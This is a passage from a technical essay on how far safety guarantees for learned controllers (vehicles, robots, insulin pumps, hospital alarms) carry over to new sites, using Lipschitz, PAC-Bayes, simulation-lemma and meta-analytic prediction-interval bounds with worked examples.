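x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.05 · x_t + disturbance = 0.95 · x_t + disturbance

Here K is 0.95, but an assessor who knows only the separate Lipschitz constants would get a higher value. The car's position carries over with a factor of 1, and the controller's output changes by up to 0.05 for each metre of difference, in an unknown direction. To be safe, the assessor assumes that the two add up, which gives a K of 1.05. After 100 steps, the magnification limit is then 2,610, compared with 19.9 if the assessor can use the fact that the controller steers towards the centre.

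Even a good controller may not reduce a deviation at every step. A gust can give the car sideways speed, so the car drifts further from the centre before the steering brings it back. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, use a weaker condition, in which a deviation after t steps is at most M · β^t times its initial size, with β below 1. The factor M allows for temporary growth. If M is 5 and β is 0.95, the limit on the accumulated effect of disturbances in a linear system rises from 20 times d to 100 times d.

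Al Makdah and colleagues also trained controllers to imitate an expert while capping the controller's Lipschitz constant. For a simulated vehicle following a path, the expert's constant was 0.51. With a cap of 1, the learned controller copied the expert exactly. With a cap of 0.1, it followed the path less well, but measurement errors hardly affected it. The same errors made the expert and its exact copy perform worse.

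A very low cap does not by itself make a controller safe. In the lane example, a controller with a constant of zero never changes its steering, so K is 1 and every disturbance permanently shifts the car's position. The guarantee that Al Makdah and colleagues prove also depends on how strongly the vehicle responds to its controls, which an assessor would have to know at the target site.

It also isn't enough for a controller to imitate an expert closely on recorded runs, for the same reason that tests on recorded drives are weak evidence. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* that the controller's average one-step error on those runs doesn't directly indicate its closed-loop performance.

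### Finding the constant for a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, called the matrix's operator norm. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, and this step has a constant of 1.

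The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two positive numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant of the two layers together is 1 because they leave both numbers unchanged. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds one million, although the true constant is still 1.

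One can also feed the network many pairs of similar inputs and record the largest magnification. This may underestimate the true maximum, since an untested pair could have a larger magnification. The estimate is useful for finding problems but can't support a guarantee.

### Contact, mode switches and alarm thresholds

Some systems have no finite constant. If a robot's gripper comes down a millimetre to one side, it may hit the rim of a cup and knock the cup over instead of picking it up. A planner that can pass a parked van on either side may switch sides because of a tiny difference in position. Human decisions can also change behaviour abruptly, as when a remote assistant's "No" led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin.

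Alarm thresholds have the same effect in hospitals. If the alert threshold is 37, a patient who scores 37 gets a nurse's attention and one who scores 36 may not, even if they are almost equally ill. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose gradually fits the smoothness assumption better, but one that also shuts off below a set glucose level still changes abruptly at that level.

Margins can help here too, if the assessor records how close each run came to a switching point and counts close runs as possible failures. But in a closed loop, the margin has to hold at every step. If 0.1% of steps come too close, up to 10% of 100-step runs contain at least one such step. For an alarm, a new laboratory that changed scores by up to three points could change whether the alarm goes off for any patient with a score between 34 and 40. If many patients have scores in that range, the bound is correct but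 too loose to be useful.

### A guarantee for learned controllers

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, combine a Wasserstein bound with an allowance for limited training data. Their result has the form

average target cost ≤ average training cost + ρ · L + sampling term

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, for every target site within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the source.

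The sampling term comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees for a controller drawn at random from a distribution. The designers choose a distribution P over controllers before seeing any data, and training turns it into a new distribution Q. All three terms are averages over controllers drawn from Q. With n training runs, the sampling term is

√( 2 · E[σ²] · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

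The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) grows as training moves Q away from P, so the term penalizes controllers that fit the training data too closely. σ limits how much the cost varies from run to run. Most PAC-Bayes results require a fixed cap on the cost, but this one lets σ differ between controllers, so a very bad controller that Q almost never picks barely loosens the bound.

The second term, ρ · L, is the bound from the start of this section. Herceg and Antunes mention earlier PAC-Bayes work on robots in new environments that penalised every controller equally for a mismatch between sites. Here L depends on the controller, so training can reduce the penalty by favouring controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances.

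For linear systems, they calculate L from the whole run at once. They collect the initial state and all the disturbances of a run into one vector w. The states and control inputs, each weighted by its importance, are then M·w, where the matrix M depends on the controller, and the cost is the length of M·w. For two disturbance vectors w and w′,

| |M·w| − |M·w′| | ≤ |M·(w − w′)| ≤ ‖M‖ · |w − w′|

so L is the operator norm ‖M‖. M describes the system with the controller already in the loop, and this avoids the problem with the lane-keeping controller. If the cost depends only on the car's position, ‖M‖ is at most 20 there however long the run, because M includes the fact that the car steers towards the centre. For normally distributed disturbances with the same standard deviation in every direction, σ is that standard deviation times ‖M‖, so a smaller norm reduces both the penalty and the sampling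 term.

Herceg and Antunes tested the method on a double integrator, a simulated object that the controller moves by changing its velocity. Each run lasted ten steps. The vector w had 22 entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 during training, and ρ was 0.08. They then shifted the disturbances and measured the cost. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, with ρ set to zero, failed for every size of training set because it was below the measured cost. The robust bound stayed above the measured cost, and the robust controller had a lower cost than the ordinary one under the shifted disturbances.

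However, they chose a shift that moved the average disturbance but stayed inside the assumed radius, where the theorem already guarantees that the robust bound holds with 95% probability. The test shows that an ordinary bound can fail after a modest shift, but it can't show that a real target site would lie within 0.08 of the source.

Even this protection requires a large penalty. A shift of 0.08 spread evenly over the 22 entries moves each one by 0.017, less than one standard deviation. The average length of w in training is at most 0.02 · √22, or 0.094, so the expected training cost is at most 0.094 · ‖M‖. The penalty is 0.08 · ‖M‖, at least 85% of that cost for any controller. More training data doesn't reduce the penalty. With 1,000 runs and a KL of 10 (an invented value), the sampling term would be about 0.004 · ‖M‖, a twentieth of the penalty.

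Someone also has to choose ρ, and the sampling problem in the ten-feature example is much worse with 22 features. Kuhn and colleagues give a general rate of N^(−1/m) for the estimation error with N cases and m features, so halving the error with 22 features takes about four million times as much data. Estimating ρ is far easier if only the average disturbance changes, but this requires another assumption about the target site.

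The guarantee also limits the average cost rather than the probability of failure. Markov's inequality gives a limit on probability, since at most one run in k can have a cost of k times the average or more. To guarantee fewer than one failure in 1,000 this way, the cost of a failure would have to be more than 1,000 times the guaranteed average, a condition few controllers could meet. The guarantee also requires that only the disturbances differ between the sites, so the object must respond to its controls in the same way at both. Herceg and Antunes leave uncertainty about that response to future work.

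## What if the controlled system itself responds differently?

The bounds so far assume that the controlled system responds to an action in the same way at both sites. Under dynamics shift, the response differs. For example, a robot trained in a simulator may encounter friction that was modeled incorrectly in the simulator. Such a difference may be tiny in a single step, but we need to know how much harm it can add up to over a whole run.

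### The simulation lemma

Researchers who train controllers often measure safety by an expected discounted cost. The controller incurs a cost c between 0 and 1 at each step, and later costs count for less:

C = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a controller that incurs the full cost at every step has a C of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the highest possible value.

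Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards at the target. Now imagine a run that follows the source's dynamics for its first k steps and the target's dynamics after that. If k is 0, the whole run takes place at the target and costs C_target. As k grows, the cost approaches C_source. Raising k by one changes a single transition, which changes the expected cost by

γ^(k+1) · E[V(next state at source) − V(next state at target)]

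The average is over the states and actions that occur at step k at the source. Adding up these changes over all k gives exactly C_source − C_target.

If the total variation between the two next-state distributions is at most ε in every state, each average is at most ε/(1 − γ), because V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The powers of γ add up to γ/(1 − γ), so

|C_target − C_source| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the simulation lemma bounds the difference in cost between source and target at 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. A controller with zero cost at the source could therefore have a cost of 99 out of a possible 100 at the target without violating the bound.

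That bound is about twice as large as it needs to be, because the lemma counts new mismatches even after the runs have diverged. One can pair the runs at the two sites so that they stay identical with a probability of at least 0.99 per step. The expected costs at step t then differ by at most 1 − 0.99^t, and the discounted total difference is at most 49.7. No smaller bound is possible, because the difference is exactly that large for a machine that has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently at the target and never breaks down at the source.

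Counting each failure only once doesn't help much. If a run ends at its first failure and that failure counts as 1, V is at most 1 and the bound becomes γε/(1 − γ), which is 0.99 out of a possible 1. To bring the bound down to the limit of 0.001 used earlier, ε would have to be about 0.00001. An assessor would have to rule out a difference in more than about one transition in 100,000 for every state and action that could occur.

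Total variation also treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. For the robot that stopped in 2.0 metres at one site and 2.1 at the other, it is 1, and the lemma gives a bound of 9,900 where the maximum possible is 100.

### Using smoothness

A smooth V gives a better bound, because small errors in the next state then have small consequences. If V has a Lipschitz constant L and the next-state distributions are within a Wasserstein distance W, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound from the previous section limits each average to L · W. The result is

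|C_target − C_source| ≤ γLW/(1 − γ)

Suppose the lane-keeping controller removes 5% of the car's deviation at each step, and the cost is the distance from the centre in metres, capped at 1. Two runs that start a metre apart are at most 0.95^t metres apart after t steps, so L is at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 16.8. If, at each step, a second car's steering puts it 1 mm from where the first would have gone, the bound is 99 × 16.8 × 0.001, or 1.7 out of 100. The true difference reaches that value if the error always pushes the car in the same direction.

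This good result depends on the controller's corrections shrinking deviations. If deviations persisted, L would be 100 and the bound 9.9. If they grew by 5% per step, faster than discounting reduces their weight, this calculation would give no finite L.

L is also a property of the target, since V is the cost there. The same derivation works with the simulator and target swapped, so that V is the cost in the simulator, but the mismatch must then be averaged over the states the controller visits at the target. Either way, part of the calculation depends on how the controller behaves at the target, where nobody has run it yet.

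### Training against disagreement among simulators

Developers commonly prepare a robot for unknown dynamics with domain randomisation. They train it in many simulators with different masses, friction or motor strengths, and hope that the real machine behaves like one of them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot trained this way can break a safety limit even if every simulator is close to reality.

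Their counterexample has a starting state and two others that a run can never leave once it enters them. One of these gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. With an error of 0.01, the probabilities of entering the state with the cost are as follows.

| | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 51% | 52% |
| Action B | 50% | 51% |

The Wasserstein distance between any simulator and reality is 0.01. Entering the costly state incurs a discounted cost of 99, and the limit on the average cost is 0.51 × 99 = 50.49. Training selects action A, which earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. In reality, its cost is 0.52 × 99 = 51.48, which exceeds the limit, while action B would have been safe. The excess is 2%, but the construction works for any error up to 0.25, so no positive error is small enough to guarantee that domain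 randomisation is safe.

As and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the cost c during training. At each step, a group of simulators with different parameters predicts the next state from the same state and action. The penalty is λv, where v is the sum of the variances of the predicted coordinates, so the controller learns to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ widely. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, v is highest when the pole is nearly upright, because a small push can then tip it either way.

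The lemma requires a penalty of at least γLW at each step. W is unknown, so v has to be used in its place. The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is safe but would make the penalty a hundred times as large as necessary at a discount of 0.99. The experiments set λ separately.

Disagreement among simulators is only indirect evidence about reality. In the counterexample, all the simulators are identical, so the variance in their predictions comes entirely from chance and would stay the same if the real probabilities were much worse. To rule this out, As and colleagues assume that the real next-state distribution is within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the average simulator's in every state. They also assume a bounded set of states, a smooth V for every controller, and simulator predictions that never collapse to a single point. Even then, their bound on W includes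 a term proportional to the assumed divergence, which simulation cannot measure.

SPiDR nevertheless worked in tests with fairly large errors. In one simulated task, a race-car controller trained on a simple model without tyre forces and then drove in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method tested that kept the cost within its limit. Domain randomisation failed in a race-car test even after the researchers widened the range of its throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

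They then tested controllers trained in simulation on two real robots. In five trials, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In ten trials, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands while keeping its joints out of the outer quarter of their range. SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both robots. Domain randomisation had met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. The car also performed its task better with SPiDR, because driving more cautiously kept it from overshooting the goal.

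On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an existing method for robust training, followed the commands in only 12% of trials. This comparison overstates SPiDR's advantage because RAMU was trained in a single simulator without randomised parameters. For any one controller, ten trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate as high as 26%.

As and colleagues also used the real robots to choose λ. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. On the car, they tried weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, and choosing that value depends on someone's judgement of how good the simulator is. So although the method was designed to avoid target data, it benefited from using that data to choose λ.

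Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also train an agent where violations do no harm and then move it. Earlier guarantees of this kind required the dynamics relevant to safety to stay the same. Zubia and colleagues make the agent robust before the move and prove that, under an assumption they describe as mild, it stays safe when those dynamics change. Their agents remained safe in an environment with different dynamics. To rely on the proof, an assessor has to show that the assumption holds at the target, rather than that nothing relevant to safety has changed.

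### Carrying a proof to another machine

Both SPiDR and the simulation lemma bound only an average cost, so some runs can still end badly. A barrier certificate proves that no run from a given set of starting states ever becomes unsafe. It consists of a function B of the state, which is low where runs start and high where the system is unsafe, and a proof that under the controller, B never rises from the low level to the high one.

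Finding such a function can take hours of computation. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, keep the source's certificate and change the controller instead. A neural network learns which action brings the target machine to the state the source machine would have reached next. If the network did this perfectly, the target would follow the same safe path as the source.

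Small errors are acceptable because the conditions on B include a margin, η. Nadali and colleagues require B to be at most −η at the start and above η in every unsafe state, and to fall by at least η at every step. The last condition can't literally hold for a positive η, because B is bounded and can't fall by a fixed amount forever. It is enough to require that whenever B is at most 0, it is at most −η at the next step. If the target's next state is within distance e of the source's, B is higher there by at most L_B · e, where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B. As long as L_B · e is at most η, B stays at or below 0 and the run stays safe.

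The error e must be small in every state, but a computer can check only a finite grid. Let E be the largest error found on the grid, h the greatest distance from any state to a grid point, and S the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two controlled systems. The condition is then

L_B · (S · h + E) ≤ η

Nadali and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. Their reported constants give the values below, and all three systems pass if the source certificates satisfy the weaker condition with the same η.

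| System | Change from source to target | Left-hand side | η | Time to transfer | Time for a new certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50% longer and heavier | 0.0025 | 0.0764 | 3 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Electric motor | 20% more resistance, 10% more inductance | 0.0144 | 0.0211 | 1.5 minutes | at least 30 minutes |
| Drone | control inputs reversed | 0.0545 | 0.1 | 2 minutes | 6 hours |

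The new pendulum and the new drone both entered the unsafe region when they used the source's controller, so the transfer made a difference. The drone's reported S of 2.02 should be rechecked, because it equals the contribution of the two drones' own motion and so includes nothing for the sensitivity of their controllers. The condition would still hold if the controllers' Lipschitz constants added up to no more than about 169, which seems plausible but needs checking.

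To use this method, an assessor must be able to run or simulate the target from every grid point and must know its Lipschitz constants, not just estimate them from samples. If the grid check uses a simulator, the result applies only to the simulator and may not hold for the real machine. The size of the grid is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The drone has four, and a spacing of 0.2 gives 810,000 points. Ten variables with the same range and spacing would need about 590 trillion.

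There must also be an action that reproduces the source's behaviour. In all three tests, the change affected only the part of the motion that the controller acts on directly, so a different command could compensate for it. For example, a reversed control input is easy to undo once the network has learned the reversal. But if a car is already braking as hard as it can on a polished floor, no command will make it stop as quickly as it did on concrete.

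### From a simple model to the full machine

Engineers often train a controller on a model that leaves part of the machine out. A drone has to tilt to move sideways, for instance, and a simple model may assume that it takes up any requested tilt at once. On the real drone, a separate low-level controller turns the body towards that tilt and always lags slightly behind. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety the lag can cost:

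probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

δ is the limit on unsafe behaviour in the simple model. The tracking error is the gap between the requested and actual tilt, and e₀ is its initial value. A share α of this error remains after each step, and each change in the requested tilt adds β times the size of that change. D is the expected total size of these changes over the run. L is the most that the distribution of the drone's next position and speed can change, measured in total variation, per unit of tracking error.

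The tracking error at each step limits the mismatch between the two models at that step, and the mismatches add up over the run. Because α is below 1, each error fades over time, so the errors over the whole run sum to at most (e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

The last term can be large. In an invented example, the low-level controller halves the error at each step, so α and β are both 0.5, and the flight begins with no error. With 100 decisions per second and random disturbances of about 1 cm/s per step, L is roughly 4 per radian, so the term is about 4D. If the requested tilt changes by a total of half a radian (29 degrees) during the flight, the term is about 2 and the guaranteed probability of safety is below zero. For the term to add no more than 0.001 to the risk, the requested tilt could change by a total of only 0.014 degrees over the whole flight.

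The problem comes from total variation, as in the simulation lemma. Halving the random disturbances would double L and weaken the guarantee, although a drone in calmer air is presumably easier to fly safely. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one, since it shows that faster tracking and smoother requests both reduce the risk. In a navigation task with a four-rotor drone, Rabiei and colleagues found that safety after the move did depend on how well the low-level controller tracked the requests it received.

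To apply the guarantee, an assessor has to measure the tracking constants on the full machine and know how much the requested tilt will change. The two models must also agree exactly whenever the actual tilt equals the requested one, so the guarantee covers the lag that the simple model leaves out but not errors in what it includes. A drone carrying an unmodelled parcel would violate this condition, because the same tilt and thrust would produce a different acceleration.

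### From one patient to another

Patients differ in ways that a controller may be unable to detect at first. Suppose two people have the same glucose reading of 160 mg/dL and the same recorded history, but one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in one and 60 in the other. Two units bring the less sensitive person to 100, which is normal, but the more sensitive person to 40, which is dangerously low. One unit brings the more sensitive person to 100 but leaves the other at 130. A fixed rule that uses only this information cannot give both people the right dose.

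*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose that, in the same state, one action is better than another by at least δ in one environment and worse by at least δ in a second. Any controller that can't tell the two environments apart then loses at least δ/2 in one of them, however much training data it has. Han and Feng's own controller estimates which environment it is in from a limited number of transitions observed after deployment. It acts cautiously while the estimate is poor and takes more risk as the estimate improves. That suits insulin dosing in principle, but the controller would be dosing the patient while still learning how they respond.

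Insulin dosing also provides the best-known case of a regulator accepting a simulator as evidence. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of automated dosing. It contained 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, and each patient had their own parameters for how the body absorbs and uses glucose and insulin. Developers could therefore test a dosing algorithm on a range of human responses that a small animal trial could not provide.

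The simulator replaced only animal testing, and developers still had to run trials in people. Visentin and colleagues reported in 2014 that the simulator's glucose traces matched those from a clinical trial. That match supports using the simulator for the meals and doses in that trial, but it is weaker evidence for illness, hard exercise or a blocked pump tube.

Control-IQ, an insulin-pump algorithm that grew out of the Virginia group's work, has been studied in both a trial and ordinary use. It isn't a learned controller in the strict sense, since engineers designed its rules and doctors set several parameters for each patient. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, gave it to 112 of 168 participants. Their share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed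 at 59%. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found a rise from about 64% to 74% among about 9,000 users.

The gain was about ten percentage points in both studies. However, the second study had no control group and included only people with a full year of data, so it left out those who gave up on the device early. The result probably also carries over better because a doctor has already adjusted the pump to each patient's sensitivity.

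Time in range is a poor measure of the rarest and most serious harms. Nobody in the trial had a severe episode of low glucose, but the 112 people who used the algorithm did so for a combined total of only about 56 years. Zero episodes in that time is compatible with a rate of up to about five per 100 patients per year.

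## What do records from several sites say about the next one?

The methods so far compare one source site with one target. When a controller has already run at several sites, an assessor can also use the variation in its performance between them. If the next site is of the same kind, performance there should differ from performance at the earlier sites by about as much as the earlier sites differ from each other.

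### Exchangeable sites

Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) describes it as a judgement that the true results may differ between places, but nobody can tell in advance which will be higher. Formally, shuffling the sites' labels doesn't change the joint probability of the results. Under broad conditions, one can then treat the results as independent draws from a single distribution that describes an imagined population of sites.

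Sites can differ a great deal and still be exchangeable, unless the assessor knows something about a site that bears on its result. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the example of a trial in several hospitals. Knowing a hospital's name doesn't help predict its results if every hospital gives the same treatment, but it does if the doses differ. Epic's sepsis model did worse at large referral hospitals, so a referral hospital is not exchangeable with a group of community hospitals. The assessor can adjust for hospital type and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable, but this requires enough hospitals of each type.

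Suppose an alarm has run at nine hospitals and is about to move to a tenth. If the ten are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the tenth is worse than all nine is at most 10%. This limit holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

Suppose the alarm meets a safety standard at all nine hospitals. If a share s of hospitals in the population meets the standard, the probability that nine randomly chosen hospitals all meet it is s⁹. That probability is 5% when s is 0.72, so the assessor can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 72% of hospitals meet the standard. To claim 99% with the same confidence, the assessor would need 299 hospitals that all meet it. Few records include that many hospitals. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) analyzes 53,561 intensive-care stays in the eICU database, but they come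 from only 206 hospitals.

These formulas depend on the number of sites, so more patients at the same nine hospitals would only make each hospital's own result more precise.

### A prediction interval for the tenth hospital

Suppose the mean AUROC at the nine hospitals is 0.75 and the standard deviation between them is 0.05, with so many patients that sampling error is negligible. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

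0.75 ± 2.31 · 0.05/√9 = 0.71 to 0.79

The multiplier 2.31 comes from the t distribution and allows for estimating the standard deviation from only nine values. This interval describes the average hospital, but a tenth hospital will also differ from the average. The interval for its own result, called a prediction interval, is

0.75 ± 2.31 · 0.05 · √(1 + 1/9) = 0.63 to 0.87

With more hospitals, the confidence interval shrinks, but the prediction interval never gets much narrower than 0.65 to 0.85, because the hospitals' true AUROCs differ. An assessor may care more about a particular limit than about the whole range. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* argues for reporting the expected share of comparable studies beyond such a limit. If AUROCs are normally distributed across hospitals, the tenth hospital has about a 19% chance of falling below 0.70.

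Real records also contain sampling error, which makes hospitals look more different than they are. A random-effects meta-analysis estimates the variance between sites, τ², after allowing for this error. The prediction interval that Higgins and colleagues propose is then

mean ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean. They take t from a slightly more cautious distribution, which widens the interval in the example to between 0.625 and 0.875.

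If each hospital's AUROC has a sampling error of 0.02, the standard error of the mean is 0.018. Quadrupling the number of patients at each hospital would lower it only to 0.017, while quadrupling the number of hospitals would halve it.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five cities. Applying the formula to the logarithms of its injury crash rates in those cities gives a prediction interval for a sixth city of about 0.4 to 1.1 crashes per million miles. The interval for the pooled rate is narrower, at 0.58 to 0.78. Even 1.1 is well below the lowest human benchmark among the five cities, 1.95 in Phoenix. The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars would also have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in a sixth city like these five.

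In medicine, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pools 34 reports and finds a mean AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. A hospital that relied only on the confidence interval would be far too confident about its own results. But the reports cover different models as well as different hospitals, so the prediction interval is probably too wide for one fixed model.

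A 95% prediction interval can also cover much less than 95% of the true distribution, and someone with a single interval can't tell how much it covers. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated many meta-analyses and measured the coverage of each interval. With five studies and large differences between them, the best method covered 95% on average, but about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

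The nine-hospital example has the same weakness. Its estimated standard deviation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about 0.034 to 0.096. If the true value is 0.096, the interval from 0.63 to 0.87 covers only about 80% of hospitals, even if the estimated mean is exactly right.

### Leaving one site out

Developers with data from several sites can estimate this variation before deploying the model at a new one. In leave-one-site-out testing, they train the model on all but one site and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each site, as researchers did with the five-hospital model of corneal transplants.

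*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model that identifies dialysis patients with discrepancies in their medication, using data from 328 patients at four centres. Its AUROC was 0.723 on the patients used to build it. A bootstrap correction, which refits the model to random resamples of the patients to estimate overfitting, lowered this only to 0.701. When the researchers held out each centre in turn, the AUROCs were 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 and 0.773. The bootstrap did not show this variation because every resample came from the same four centres.

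With only 70 to 100 patients per centre, chance must explain some of the spread. The researchers also pooled all the held-out predictions and got an AUROC of 0.601, lower than the four centres' average of 0.663. The pooled figure is probably lower because pooling compares patients from different centres, and the predicted risks were much too high at one centre and too low at others.

Some models perform almost as well at a new site. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports that a model predicting death from lung cancer had an AUROC of 0.769 on its own 1,782 patients and 0.753 when its developers held out each of the four hospitals in turn.

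A system's performance can also vary much more between sites for one output than for another. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn. For survival prediction, the C-index, which is the chance of correctly ordering two patients by when the outcome occurs, averaged 0.938 and never fell below 0.904. Its standard deviation of 0.023 gives a prediction interval for a new centre of about 0.88 to almost 1. A companion network predicted the starting level of each patient's disease trajectory. It explained 62% of the variation in that level at its best centre and 3% at its worst.

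The lowest C-index came from the largest centre, which had 41% of the patients. Either outcomes at that centre were harder to predict, or the model did worse because holding the centre out removed so much training data. Leave-one-site-out testing can't separate these explanations, because it tests a slightly different model for each site and never the final one.

Developers also need to check calibration in this way. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* is a Dutch study of pregnancies in which the baby grew too slowly. It found an AUROC of 0.82, with no detectable variation between hospitals. The match between average predicted and observed risk did vary, mostly because of one hospital with few patients. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) draws prediction intervals around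 the whole calibration curve, so that a new centre can see how far its own curve might plausibly be from the average.

### Robots in sampled rooms

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply the same idea to robots. Each room or obstacle course is one draw from an unknown population of environments, just as each hospital was above. PAC-Bayes theory then limits the robot's expected cost in new environments from the same population. (The Wasserstein version by Herceg and Antunes also allows for a population that has shifted.)

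As before, P and Q are the distributions over controllers before and after training. With N sampled environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

success in new environments ≥ success in sampled environments − √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

At 99% confidence, the subtracted term is at least 0.20 for 100 environments and 0.07 for 1,000, even if training leaves Q equal to P.

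Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, tested this on a four-legged robot that uses a camera to find its way through furnished rooms. One policy heads for the goal, and a backup policy takes over when it predicts that the robot would come too close to an obstacle. The researchers trained both in simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. They then used 1,000 simulated rooms with realistic layouts, the "Lab" of the title, to adjust the distribution over controllers. To calculate the bound, they ran 1,000 controllers in each room. N is still 1,000, because it counts rooms rather than the million combinations of room and controller.

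| | Guaranteed (99% confidence) | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| Reached the goal without collision | 0.701 | 0.786 | 0.767 |

The guarantee held in both settings and was within about 0.09 of the result in new simulated rooms. Without the backup policy, an earlier PAC-Bayes method could guarantee only a 0.304 probability of avoiding collisions. Still, a guarantee of 0.708 allows collisions in up to 29% of runs. Much stronger guarantees would take far more rooms. Even with no failures and Q equal to P, the tighter version of the formula that Hsu and colleagues use would need roughly 10,000 rooms to limit the failure rate to 0.001.

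The real-world result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The robot avoided collisions in 26 of 30 runs, three in each of ten rooms at Princeton University. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 0.69 to 0.96, which extends slightly below the guarantee. The researchers also picked rooms that resembled the simulated ones in furniture and difficulty. The theorem assumes that real and simulated rooms come from the same population, and a test in rooms chosen for their resemblance can't show whether that holds for other rooms.

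In three runs, all in the same room, the robot neither collided nor reached its goal because the backup policy kept steering it away from the centre. An average over rooms can hide a room where the robot always fails. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) distinguishes a guarantee for one random case at a new site from a guarantee that covers most cases at most new sites. A 90% guarantee of the first kind could mean 90% success at every site, or 100% at nine sites and zero at the tenth. A hospital deciding whether to switch on an alarm needs a guarantee that covers most cases at most new sites.

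### Is the next site from the same population?

Nobody chooses hospitals or cities at random. Companies have good reason to start where the work is easy, such as a dry city with wide roads, and hospitals that volunteer early probably have more technical staff than most. If developers work through sites from easiest to hardest, the tenth site is almost certain to be worse than any of the first nine, so the 10% limit doesn't apply.

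An assessor can partly check whether sites are exchangeable by comparing their performance with the order in which they joined. If order is unrelated to performance, there is only a 1 in 84 chance that the three newest of nine sites are also the three worst, so that pattern would be good evidence against exchangeability. However, software updates may improve the later results and hide the trend, and no check on past sites can rule out that the next one is unusual.

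The sites in a record may also be more alike than the sites they are meant to represent. *Development and validation of a machine learning–based model for diagnosing perioperative malnutrition* tested its model at a hospital not used in training, but acknowledges that all four hospitals were in the same region, around Xi'an, China. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools counts each site in a multi-site study as an independent report, although nine of its sepsis sites belong to one network. Hospitals in a network may share laboratories, staff training and record-keeping habits, so the variation between them probably understates how different an outside hospital could be.

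The earlier sites have to resemble the new one in how staff work as well as in who the patients are. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may carry over to new patients but not to new measurement practices. If a model uses the timing of measurements, its record at nine hospitals that check blood pressure every hour is weak evidence of how it will perform at one that checks every four hours.

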